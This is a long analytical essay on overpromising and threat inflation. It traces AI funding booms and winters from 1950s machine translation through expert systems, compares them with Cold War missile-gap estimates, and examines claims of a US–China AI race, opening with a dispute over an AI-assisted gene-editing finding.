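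Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected this "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Anthropic's own research document had not established what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Amodei had hedged twice, so his sentence would count as cautious on the scale that Sumner and colleagues used for causes. But he had gone from a pattern in DNA to a possible medical tool, much as a press officer might turn a finding in mice into a claim about patients. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, so some investors may have taken his statement as more than a suspicion. In both cases the boldest wording came from an executive one step away from the technical work, where the certainty trough would lead us to expect it.

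The other dispute was over the word "novel". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the key pattern more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had regularly used Claude for three years and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work, and noted that the company had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme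 itself. A leading mathematician had recently raised a similar concern about OpenAI, saying he had been using its AI on a problem that the company then claimed to have solved.

Both sides of the enzyme dispute have something to gain. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and Mestre would like credit for four years of work. Dated drafts could show when his team found the pattern, which would settle who was first, but not whether Claude found it independently.

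## Did broken promises end the AI funding booms of the 1960s to the 1990s?

Funders often had reasons other than broken promises to stop paying for AI research, and one historian doubts that the first of the two slumps known as "AI winters" happened at all. In the standard story, which is partly true, researchers promised thinking machines, governments paid for them, and the money dried up in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s because the machines never came. This story has made AI the usual example of a field that funders punished for promising too much. If funders reliably did that, a researcher would lose more by exaggerating than she gained.

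### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The experiment was small, with 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Hutchins quotes Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind it, as predicting that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating in important areas of several languages. Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

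The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about ten years. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put the spending at about $20 million. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks US research received closer to $12–13 million, partly because much of the military money went on computer equipment.

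The committee found that the promised translation machine didn't exist. In one test, people read physics papers 21 per cent more slowly in raw machine translation than in human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. An Air Force service in which people corrected machine output cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33 to translate the same amount by hand.

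ALPAC also asked whether anyone needed machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been "some pressing need" for machine translation. So even if the technology had arrived on time, it would have offered these funders little unless it was much cheaper than human translators.

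Sponsors had also begun to withdraw from machine translation before ALPAC reported. Hutchins notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and one at Harvard in 1964, and that Georgetown received no funding after 1963. ALPAC's report did end substantial American funding for about twenty years, but the committee had wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5–3 million a year, more than the government had been spending on machine translation.

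Whether Dostert missed his date depends on how his forecast is read. By the time of the report, Georgetown's system was running at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European atomic research centre in Italy. That might count as an "important functional area", reached a few years late. ALPAC judged the field by the bolder reading, in which a computer produces English as good as an American scientist's. It also compared the latest output unfavourably with the sentences from the 1954 demonstration. Hutchins objects that the demonstration program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems were translating an ordinary article about space biology. His objection is a fair defence of the later systems, but it is also a reason not to have based a forecast on the demonstration.

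### The perceptron and its rivals

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learns to sort patterns, which he developed with US Navy funding. The course notes *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* quote him as saying that perceptrons might one day go to the planets as "mechanical space explorers". He gave no date, so nobody could show that the prediction was overdue.

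A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt's method of adjusting the weights is guaranteed to find ones that work, if any exist. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that for some easy tasks, no weights work.

Suppose the machine should answer yes when exactly one of two lamps is lit. Each lamp's weight must then be above the threshold, so the two weights together must be more than twice the threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, because the total is zero when neither lamp is lit and the answer must be no. Twice the threshold is therefore at least as large as the threshold, so the machine will wrongly answer yes when both lamps are lit. Adding another layer between the lamps and the answer solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good way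 to train machines with several layers.

The standard account is that this proof exposed an empty promise and funders rightly gave up on neural networks, the family of machines that includes the perceptron. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes this. He argues that the verdict became official because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself and needed legitimacy. In symbolic AI, programmers give a computer explicit rules for handling symbols. Olazaran finds that the results were much more open to interpretation among researchers, who could take the proof as a limit on machines with one layer or as a reason to abandon neural networks altogether.

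Minsky and Papert had a stake in the second reading. According to Triple Ampersand (2020), they presented symbolic AI as the only way past the perceptron's limits, and Minsky ran one of the laboratories that depended on it. Papert (1988) later complained that the usual history cast him in a "romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale. Their proof is correct, but their stake is a reason to doubt the wider conclusion people drew from it.

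Funders had favoured symbolic AI over Rosenblatt's perceptron research long before the book *Perceptrons* appeared. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history that draws on Olazaran, reports that a Navy research official described the support for Rosenblatt as small next to what the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave symbolic AI. If funders had been punishing overpromising, they would have had at least as much reason to cut symbolic AI, whose leaders made equally bold claims and put dates on them.

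### Simon's dates and ARPA's money

The best-known predictions with dates came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a paper published in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were "magnificent" but not scientific writing (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to alert leaders to developments "only a decade off". In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a person can do.

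Garvey thinks the 1958 predictions persuaded ARPA to fund AI on an unprecedented scale. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI ran on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1963, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone got $2.2 million from ARPA, according to Techopedia.

But most of ARPA's money for AI went to MIT and Stanford, while Simon and Newell worked at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Carnegie Mellon did not at first rank with those two and won substantial ARPA funding only by the 1970s. ARPA also funded well-connected groups without competitive review and without requiring specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had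 taught at MIT and later returned. If ARPA had been paying for progress by the dates Simon predicted, one would expect it to have funded him first and checked whether the dates were met.

Those dates passed around 1968, and Garvey writes that ARPA began to cut AI funding when the 1970s began without the promised machines. He cites Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, who remembered his colleagues as caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much and felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Moravec said ARPA then decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

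ARPA had another reason to cut funding. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried that the armed forces had too much power over university research. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. This law, usually called the Mansfield Amendment in AI histories, applied to projects whether or not they had kept their promises. The agency became DARPA, with a D for Defense, and began to attach more conditions to its grants.

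Both explanations can be right. The new law required a laboratory to show that its work had military use, which was harder for one that had just broken its promises. One way to separate the causes would be to check whether DARPA cut basic research equally in areas of computing that had delivered what they promised. Neither Garvey nor Haigh makes that comparison.

The reasons for even a single cut can be uncertain, as with DARPA's speech understanding programme. It ran from about 1970 to 1975, and people at the time thought it had failed, although Carnegie Mellon's Raj Reddy built speech systems that Haigh calls startlingly capable. Asked in 1984 what had gone wrong, the DARPA official Ron Ohlander said he believed the programme had been sacrificed to newer things that people wanted to do. He added that most of DARPA's AI programme had stayed intact, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's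 account. Neither man is an ideal witness, because Ohlander had not been there at the time and was reassuring researchers who wanted DARPA's money, while Moravec was recalling a grievance.

### Was there a first AI winter?

In Britain the turning point was a 1973 report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but opposed funding the attempt to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. Haigh cites the historian Jon Agar, who argues that this criticism worked because AI researchers had been able to make vast promises by presenting narrow successes as steps towards general intelligence. Once somebody denied that connection, they were left with only the narrow successes.

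However, the Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which it already wanted to do. Haigh argues that it is also unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory could have set off cuts in other countries.

Haigh goes further and denies that AI as a whole declined in the 1970s. In 1973 the special interest group for AI within the main American computing society had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The whole society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

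Membership of a society costs little, though, and doesn't require a grant. Haigh's figures show that interest grew, but they don't rule out severe cuts at the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA's money. He accepts that these laboratories may have suffered, and points out that their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The winter that later writers described may therefore have been a bad decade for those researchers rather than for the whole field.

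### Expert systems and the race with Japan

Few people dispute that there was a crash at the end of the 1980s. The boom before it grew out of a narrower idea than Simon's. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Simon, wanted programs that would each copy one kind of specialist. To build one of these "expert systems", an interviewer might ask a doctor how she diagnoses blood infections, write her answers as rules, run the rules on test cases, and go back to her about the mistakes. Feigenbaum claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

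The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*). Start-ups multiplied, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred.

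Feigenbaum also needed governments, but according to Garvey, promises from AI researchers had lost their value by then, so he used a threat instead. In 1981 Japan presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it at the conference in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power. Garvey observes that the project included no plans for commercial products. Exaggerating a rival's abilities is threat inflation, but this threat also contained a promise about technology, since Japan could win with expert systems only if they worked.

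Within a few years several governments were paying for large computing programmes with AI in them. The sums are Garvey's.

| Programme | Funder | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | British government | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

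DARPA, which funded Strategic Computing, made the programme's promises itself. In 1983 it pitched the programme to Congress on its direct military uses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these as a robot vehicle for the Army, software to assist Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA's planners chose them partly because they would intrigue the armed services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster.

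Speech recognition went well, but the other projects disappointed, and DARPA gave up the robot vehicle at the end of 1987. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, which Haigh draws on, DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved the money to high-performance computing for numerical work. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. Missed goals mattered, but Congress did not punish DARPA for them. The agency's own leaders preferred to fund something else. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the same history, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature, in which case better management would not have saved them.

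Commercial customers fit the standard story better. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Most companies couldn't afford that and stopped buying. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which university researchers and start-ups had promoted with similarly bold claims at about the same time. Databases worked well enough in ordinary companies that firms such as Oracle grew rich selling them. Customers seem to have forgiven the bold claims when the product was useful.

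By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price, so even customers who were happy with AI had little reason to buy a specialized Lisp machine.

Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, and American computer scientists called the country's Fifth Generation project a failure. Garvey objects that nobody held the Western programmes to the same standard. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who said "We've got the money" and for that reason already considered the programme a success.

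### Why the insiders couldn't stop it

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual meeting in August 1984, when funding was still plentiful. Drew McDermott of Yale asked the audience to imagine that within five years the robot vehicles had failed, Japan had dropped its project, every start-up had collapsed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their work because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a phrase modelled on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

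Much of McDermott's scenario came true, although he had called both it and a milder version unlikely. Historians quote the panel because a crash followed, and panels about other disasters are forgotten. The panel is still useful evidence of what insiders understood at the time about the causes of a crash, and of why understanding them did not prevent one.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, blamed the boom itself. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but trained people were scarce, so they hired people who had read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to fail and the companies' presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense, who would not distinguish between bad AI and badly staffed AI. The researchers on the stage had no control over whom an oil company hired. A DARPA representative had also told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund, because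 companies paid people so much more to develop products.

The panel also did not agree that disappointment would be harmful. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had designed XCON, argued that customers with exaggerated hopes would simply become better informed. Ohlander expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought government funding would probably grow. He said, "We're pretty much riding the whirlwind," and doubted that much could be done to soften a fall.

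Even if they had all agreed, each would have had a reason to leave the restraint to others. Imagine that fifty research groups share the field's reputation, and one of them loses a $1 million contract to a bolder rival because it wrote a modest proposal. If its modesty spares the field $5 million of cuts later, its share of the saving is $100,000, so the field gains but the group is $900,000 worse off. Drew McDermott proposed that researchers discipline themselves and educate the public, but under his proposal every group would have been asked to accept such a loss.

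Schank had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, Schank replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He told the panel that he hadn't.

### What became of the promises

Several of the promises came true long after the funding ended. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Research on machine translation revived in the 1980s, according to Hutchins's *Machine Translation*. By 1994 translation programs were having "remarkable success" with restricted texts such as company manuals, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a programmers' magazine. Robot vehicles returned in DARPA's contests of the 2000s, which led to the first self-driving cars. Haigh traces part of that progress to work at Carnegie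 Mellon funded by Strategic Computing.

Neural networks made the strongest comeback, and since the 2010s they have been what most people mean by AI. Funders who doubted in 1969 that the perceptron would soon do anything remarkable were right, but those who predicted that the whole approach would never work were wrong. Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but they could not.

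### The caution that remained

The crashes taught researchers to be careful about what they claimed and what they called their work. Hutchins says that for years after ALPAC an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was using "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems". After the crash, people working on neural networks described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak of the boom. *Unthinking Machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) reports that Minsky and other founders of AI and cognitive science harshly criticized the field's progress at an MIT symposium. Minsky asked why nobody could send robots to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors.

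In such a field, a researcher who predicts an early date invites comparison with Simon. If she predicts a date that proves too late, few people will remember it, and in the meantime she sounds responsible. She therefore has an incentive to predict late dates, much as inexperienced stock analysts have an incentive to avoid bold forecasts. This incentive is strongest if she needs the respect of colleagues more than she needs investors.

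Schank's own forecasts may show the effect. In 1974 he expected to finish his research programme, much of which was on getting computers to understand ordinary language, in ten years. In 1984 he said that fifty might not be enough. Programs that can answer questions about a story they have just read arrived well within the fifty years, though Schank might have denied that they understand the story.

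One man's change of mind is weak evidence, and most of the other signs of caution concern what researchers called their work. Someone who called her work "pattern recognition" to please a funder may still have privately expected major advances soon. Caution was also often correct. A researcher who predicted slow progress in 1990 was right for the next twenty years, and she may have predicted it because she had watched the robot vehicles fail, not because she feared ridicule.

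## Does fear of a rival inflate threats, from the missile gap to the US–China AI race?

Edward Feigenbaum raised support for expert systems in the 1980s by warning Americans about Japan, when AI researchers' promises had stopped winning support. A warning can succeed where a promise fails because an official who ignores it may be blamed for a disaster, rather than just miss a gain. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence warrants. Political scientists have studied it mostly in defence, where governments eventually open their archives and researchers can compare the warnings with what the rival actually had.

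### Why open debate doesn't always correct a warning

Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". But disinterested analysts are hard to find. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) lists signs an outsider can look for, such as circular arguments, stricter checks on reassuring evidence than on alarming evidence, and worst-case claims about many unrelated facts. The last is the easiest to use, because an honest analyst's errors on unrelated questions are unlikely to all exaggerate the threat.

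Kaufmann studies the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one poll before the war, 69 per cent of Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, although it probably had no weapons programme beyond the planning stage. Many scholars had expected a democracy's press, experts and opposition parties to expose weak claims.

Secrecy was part of the reason. In October 2002 the White House released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but withheld forty caveats and dissents until the following July. Critics had to argue without seeing the evidence that officials had. Officials also had more authority than their critics. Over two weeks in early 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted about Iraq on the main television news programmes were American officials, and 4 per cent were Americans who expressed doubts. Politicians were also afraid of looking soft. More than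 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2002, and none of them questioned the claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme.

Some of the experts had a stake too. The government paid for intelligence from Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Saddam's fall. The Cato Institute, which generally favours a smaller military, argues more broadly that the benefits of responding to a threat go to a few people while everybody shares the cost. If a weapon costs each of 300 million Americans $10, hardly anyone will check whether the threat is real, but the company that receives the $3 billion can afford to fund studies of it.

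Analysts without a financial stake can also lean towards alarm, because they get more blame for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) observes that nobody praises an accurate estimate of an enemy's weapons, while an underestimate can bring "hell to pay". Such an analyst resembles the forecaster who names an early date because erring late would do more harm, but the harm she avoids is to her own career.

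Kaufmann thinks top officials chose their Iraq policy first and then selected evidence for it. In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), Krebs gives a different account of what went wrong in the public debate. Either way, a single war can't show how often warnings are inflated. Late-1950s estimates of Soviet missiles are better evidence, because several agencies with different interests forecast the same quantity and the true number is now known.

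### How many missiles did the Soviet Union have?

American analysts had just made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Soviet air display in 1955, apparently the same ten Bison bombers flew past in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Western observers counted at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, estimated there might be 40. Advocates of American air power, who had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, then pushed harder for more bombers, according to a 2012 post on Arms Control Wonk. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later it expected 100 to 200, according to the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a note between two White House aides. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

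By then the worry had moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik weeks later. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing the missiles. Khrushchev gained from looking strong, but a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paper that June treated his statement as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). A rival that exaggerates its strength can therefore lead the people who fear it to exaggerate the threat.

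The intelligence agencies wrote joint forecasts and recorded disagreements in footnotes. The table shows how many ICBM launchers they expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1963. The true number was 91.

| When they made the forecast | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of the joint estimate |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
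| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | accepted the joint estimate |

The August 1960 figures are from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and the September 1961 figures are from its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Forecasts for the next year were no better. In 1960 the CIA expected 150 launchers by mid-1961, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50 (CIA, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961), but there were only four.

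Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, all the agencies wrongly assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was huge and its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

In February 1960 the Air Force accepted the other agencies' estimates of 10 Soviet launchers that January and 35 by the middle of the year. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the large disparities "didn't emerge right in the beginning". They grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, where there was less evidence to constrain the numbers.

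Better evidence began to arrive in August 1960, when an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and their forecast for 1963 turned out to be right. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

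### Did each service's estimate follow its budget?

Parkinson and Potter think fear of a rival does inflate threats. They write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Air Force is the clearest case. By its figures, the Soviet Union could by mid-1961 damage most of the American bomber force's bases in one salvo, which was a strong argument for more bombers and missiles. By the Army's and Navy's figures, Soviet missiles could destroy cities but not the bomber force.

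The Air Force also argued that American spy planes had missed the missiles, and it kept a long list of suspected launch sites largely to itself. When the other agencies finally got the list, they studied about 95 locations and confirmed only one, a test range everybody already knew about. Colonel Earl McFarland, who chaired the committee that demanded the list, was himself in the Air Force.

The Army's and Navy's interests don't clearly favour a low estimate of Soviet missiles. Both competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained if the missile threat looked small. But the Navy was also building submarines to carry Polaris missiles, and the main argument for these was that a Soviet attack on air bases couldn't destroy them. That argument became stronger the more missiles the Soviet Union had. The Army wanted to deploy Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, which would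 have been pointless if few were coming. If the Navy had forecast 700 launchers, historians could have cited Polaris as the reason, so the Navy's interests don't explain the estimate it gave.

The State Department is the most useful comparison because it had no missiles to buy. In August 1960 its intelligence chief put the Soviet programme between the CIA's 400 launchers and the Air Force's 700, and in June 1961 the department's figures were again above the joint estimate. Its new intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, argued that the estimate should include the largest force the Soviet Union could have. Planning for the worst in this way produces high figures even in a department with no missile budget to defend.

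The Air Force's August 1960 forecast of 700 launchers was 609 too high, and the CIA's was 309 too high. If the CIA's figure is what an agency without missiles would have forecast, then as a rough guess, about half of the Air Force's error came from something other than its budget. The CIA is an imperfect comparison because it was under pressure too. At a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson asked why the agencies had changed the yardstick for measuring the threat, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had to defend having become less alarmed. Several influential senators, including John Kennedy, supported the Air Force generals who criticised the government's defence policy.

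The Army made the best argument at the time. Its intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the other agencies were dismissing the lack of launch sites as insufficient evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Soviet sites found in 1961 had eight launchers each, so the CIA's forecast of 150 launchers implies about 19 sites. If spy planes had photographed a tenth of the areas where missiles were likely to be, the chance of missing all 19 would have been 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 14 per cent. The chance would have been 7 per cent for the Air Force's 200 launchers at 25 sites, and 53 per cent for the Army and Navy's 50 launchers at about six sites. These odds are only approximate because the sites weren't all complete in 1960, but finding nothing should still have moved everyone towards the lower figure.

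Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, came close to this reasoning. They asked American contractors what building missile bases involved and worked out that a large Soviet programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers. They couldn't explain why nobody had seen any sign of these workers. Until the satellite photographs arrived, the CIA reduced its estimate by much less than their absence warranted.

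### Team B and the threats that analysts missed

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, use its secret evidence to write an alternative assessment of Soviet aims. Team B accused the CIA of consistently underestimating the Soviet threat. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The newspaper describes both the team and its creators as hard-line. If so, the choice of members could have led to an alarming estimate even if they reported exactly what they believed.

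Experts still disagree about how wrong Team B was. *Team B*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the CIA proved wrong. But Arms Control Wonk finds that the CIA tended to underestimate the growth of Soviet weapons programmes in the 1970s before overestimating the threat in the 1980s. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the episode but declined to judge whose estimates were correct. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of Team B's report with approval and argues that the faults Team B criticised, such as looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, still weaken American assessments.

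Analysts have also missed real dangers. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than most intelligence agencies had believed.

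International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work in the 1980s, which made later exaggeration of the threat easier to believe. When they reported in 2003 that Iraq had no active nuclear programme, Vice-President Dick Cheney replied that they had consistently underestimated Saddam. Kaufmann calls the inspectors' record better than that of more alarmist critics, and on the evidence of 2003 he is right, but Cheney was correct about the 1980s. A rule of always discounting warnings would also have failed in 1949.

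### Who says that America is racing China, and what do they want?

*The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how both American parties have long used fear to win support, with China as one of two examples. AI became part of the argument about China in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, and asked for much more public money for AI research. The following year the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2024 another commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

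In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones. The company had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, which excluded earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. On 27 January the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik was a real achievement, but people wrongly inferred a missile gap from it.

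In February the American government asked for public comment on AI policy, and companies replied in March. OpenAI warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for protection from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Google made similar requests and complained that some export rules burdened American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and government testing of powerful models. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has argued that the controls help its Chinese competitors. All four companies could use the claim that China is close behind, but each favored policies that suited its business.

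A rival is most useful to a lobbyist when it is close enough to be frightening but not so far ahead that the contest is lost, so statements about China's position are worth checking. Unlike Soviet missiles in 1960, Chinese models are easy to inspect, because many Chinese companies publish them for anyone to download.

### A small gap and a race are different claims

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch combined scores on many tests into one index and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each level that an American model had reached. On this measure the companies were right that China is close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had an interest in the answer when he argued for stricter chip controls a year earlier, but the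 figure he gave for DeepSeek was similar to Epoch's independent estimate.

The measure covers only released models, so it misses any that American companies have built but not yet released. It may also overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on tests. And a company can stay seven months behind by copying without being able to take the lead. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a method that works only while another company is ahead.

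The two countries are further apart in computing power. Epoch's figures for May 2025 put about 75 per cent of the capacity of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data cover only a small part of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may be more secretive, so the true gap could be smaller. American analysts in 1961 faced a similar choice of what to count. The Soviet Union had only a few missiles that could reach the United States but 250 to 300 launchers for missiles aimed mostly at Europe, so judgments of its strength depended on which missiles analysts considered important.

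Saying that the two countries are racing to AGI implies that China wants to get there first, and suggests that the winner will keep a lasting advantage. A seven-month gap isn't evidence for either assumption. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if there was no race, because it might discourage cooperation and push developers to neglect safety. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach AGI first and dominate others with it.

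Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The 2017 plan set targets for the size of China's AI industry, and the "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. A government that mainly wanted AGI would probably have written a different plan. But China's top leaders called for attention to AGI in April 2023, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. Public documents can also mislead. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but continued to develop them.

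The dispute over Soviet missiles was also about Moscow's aims. The Air Force argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority rather than just deterrence, and it inferred a large number of missiles from that aim. A claim about a threat is hard to disprove when the main evidence is the rival's intentions, and the people who make it have little reason to revise it.

A race could also begin because people expect one. If each government expects the other to rush, each has a reason to rush first, just as ten firms may all invest once each expects the others to. That would make the early warnings look accurate even if they were unfounded at the time.

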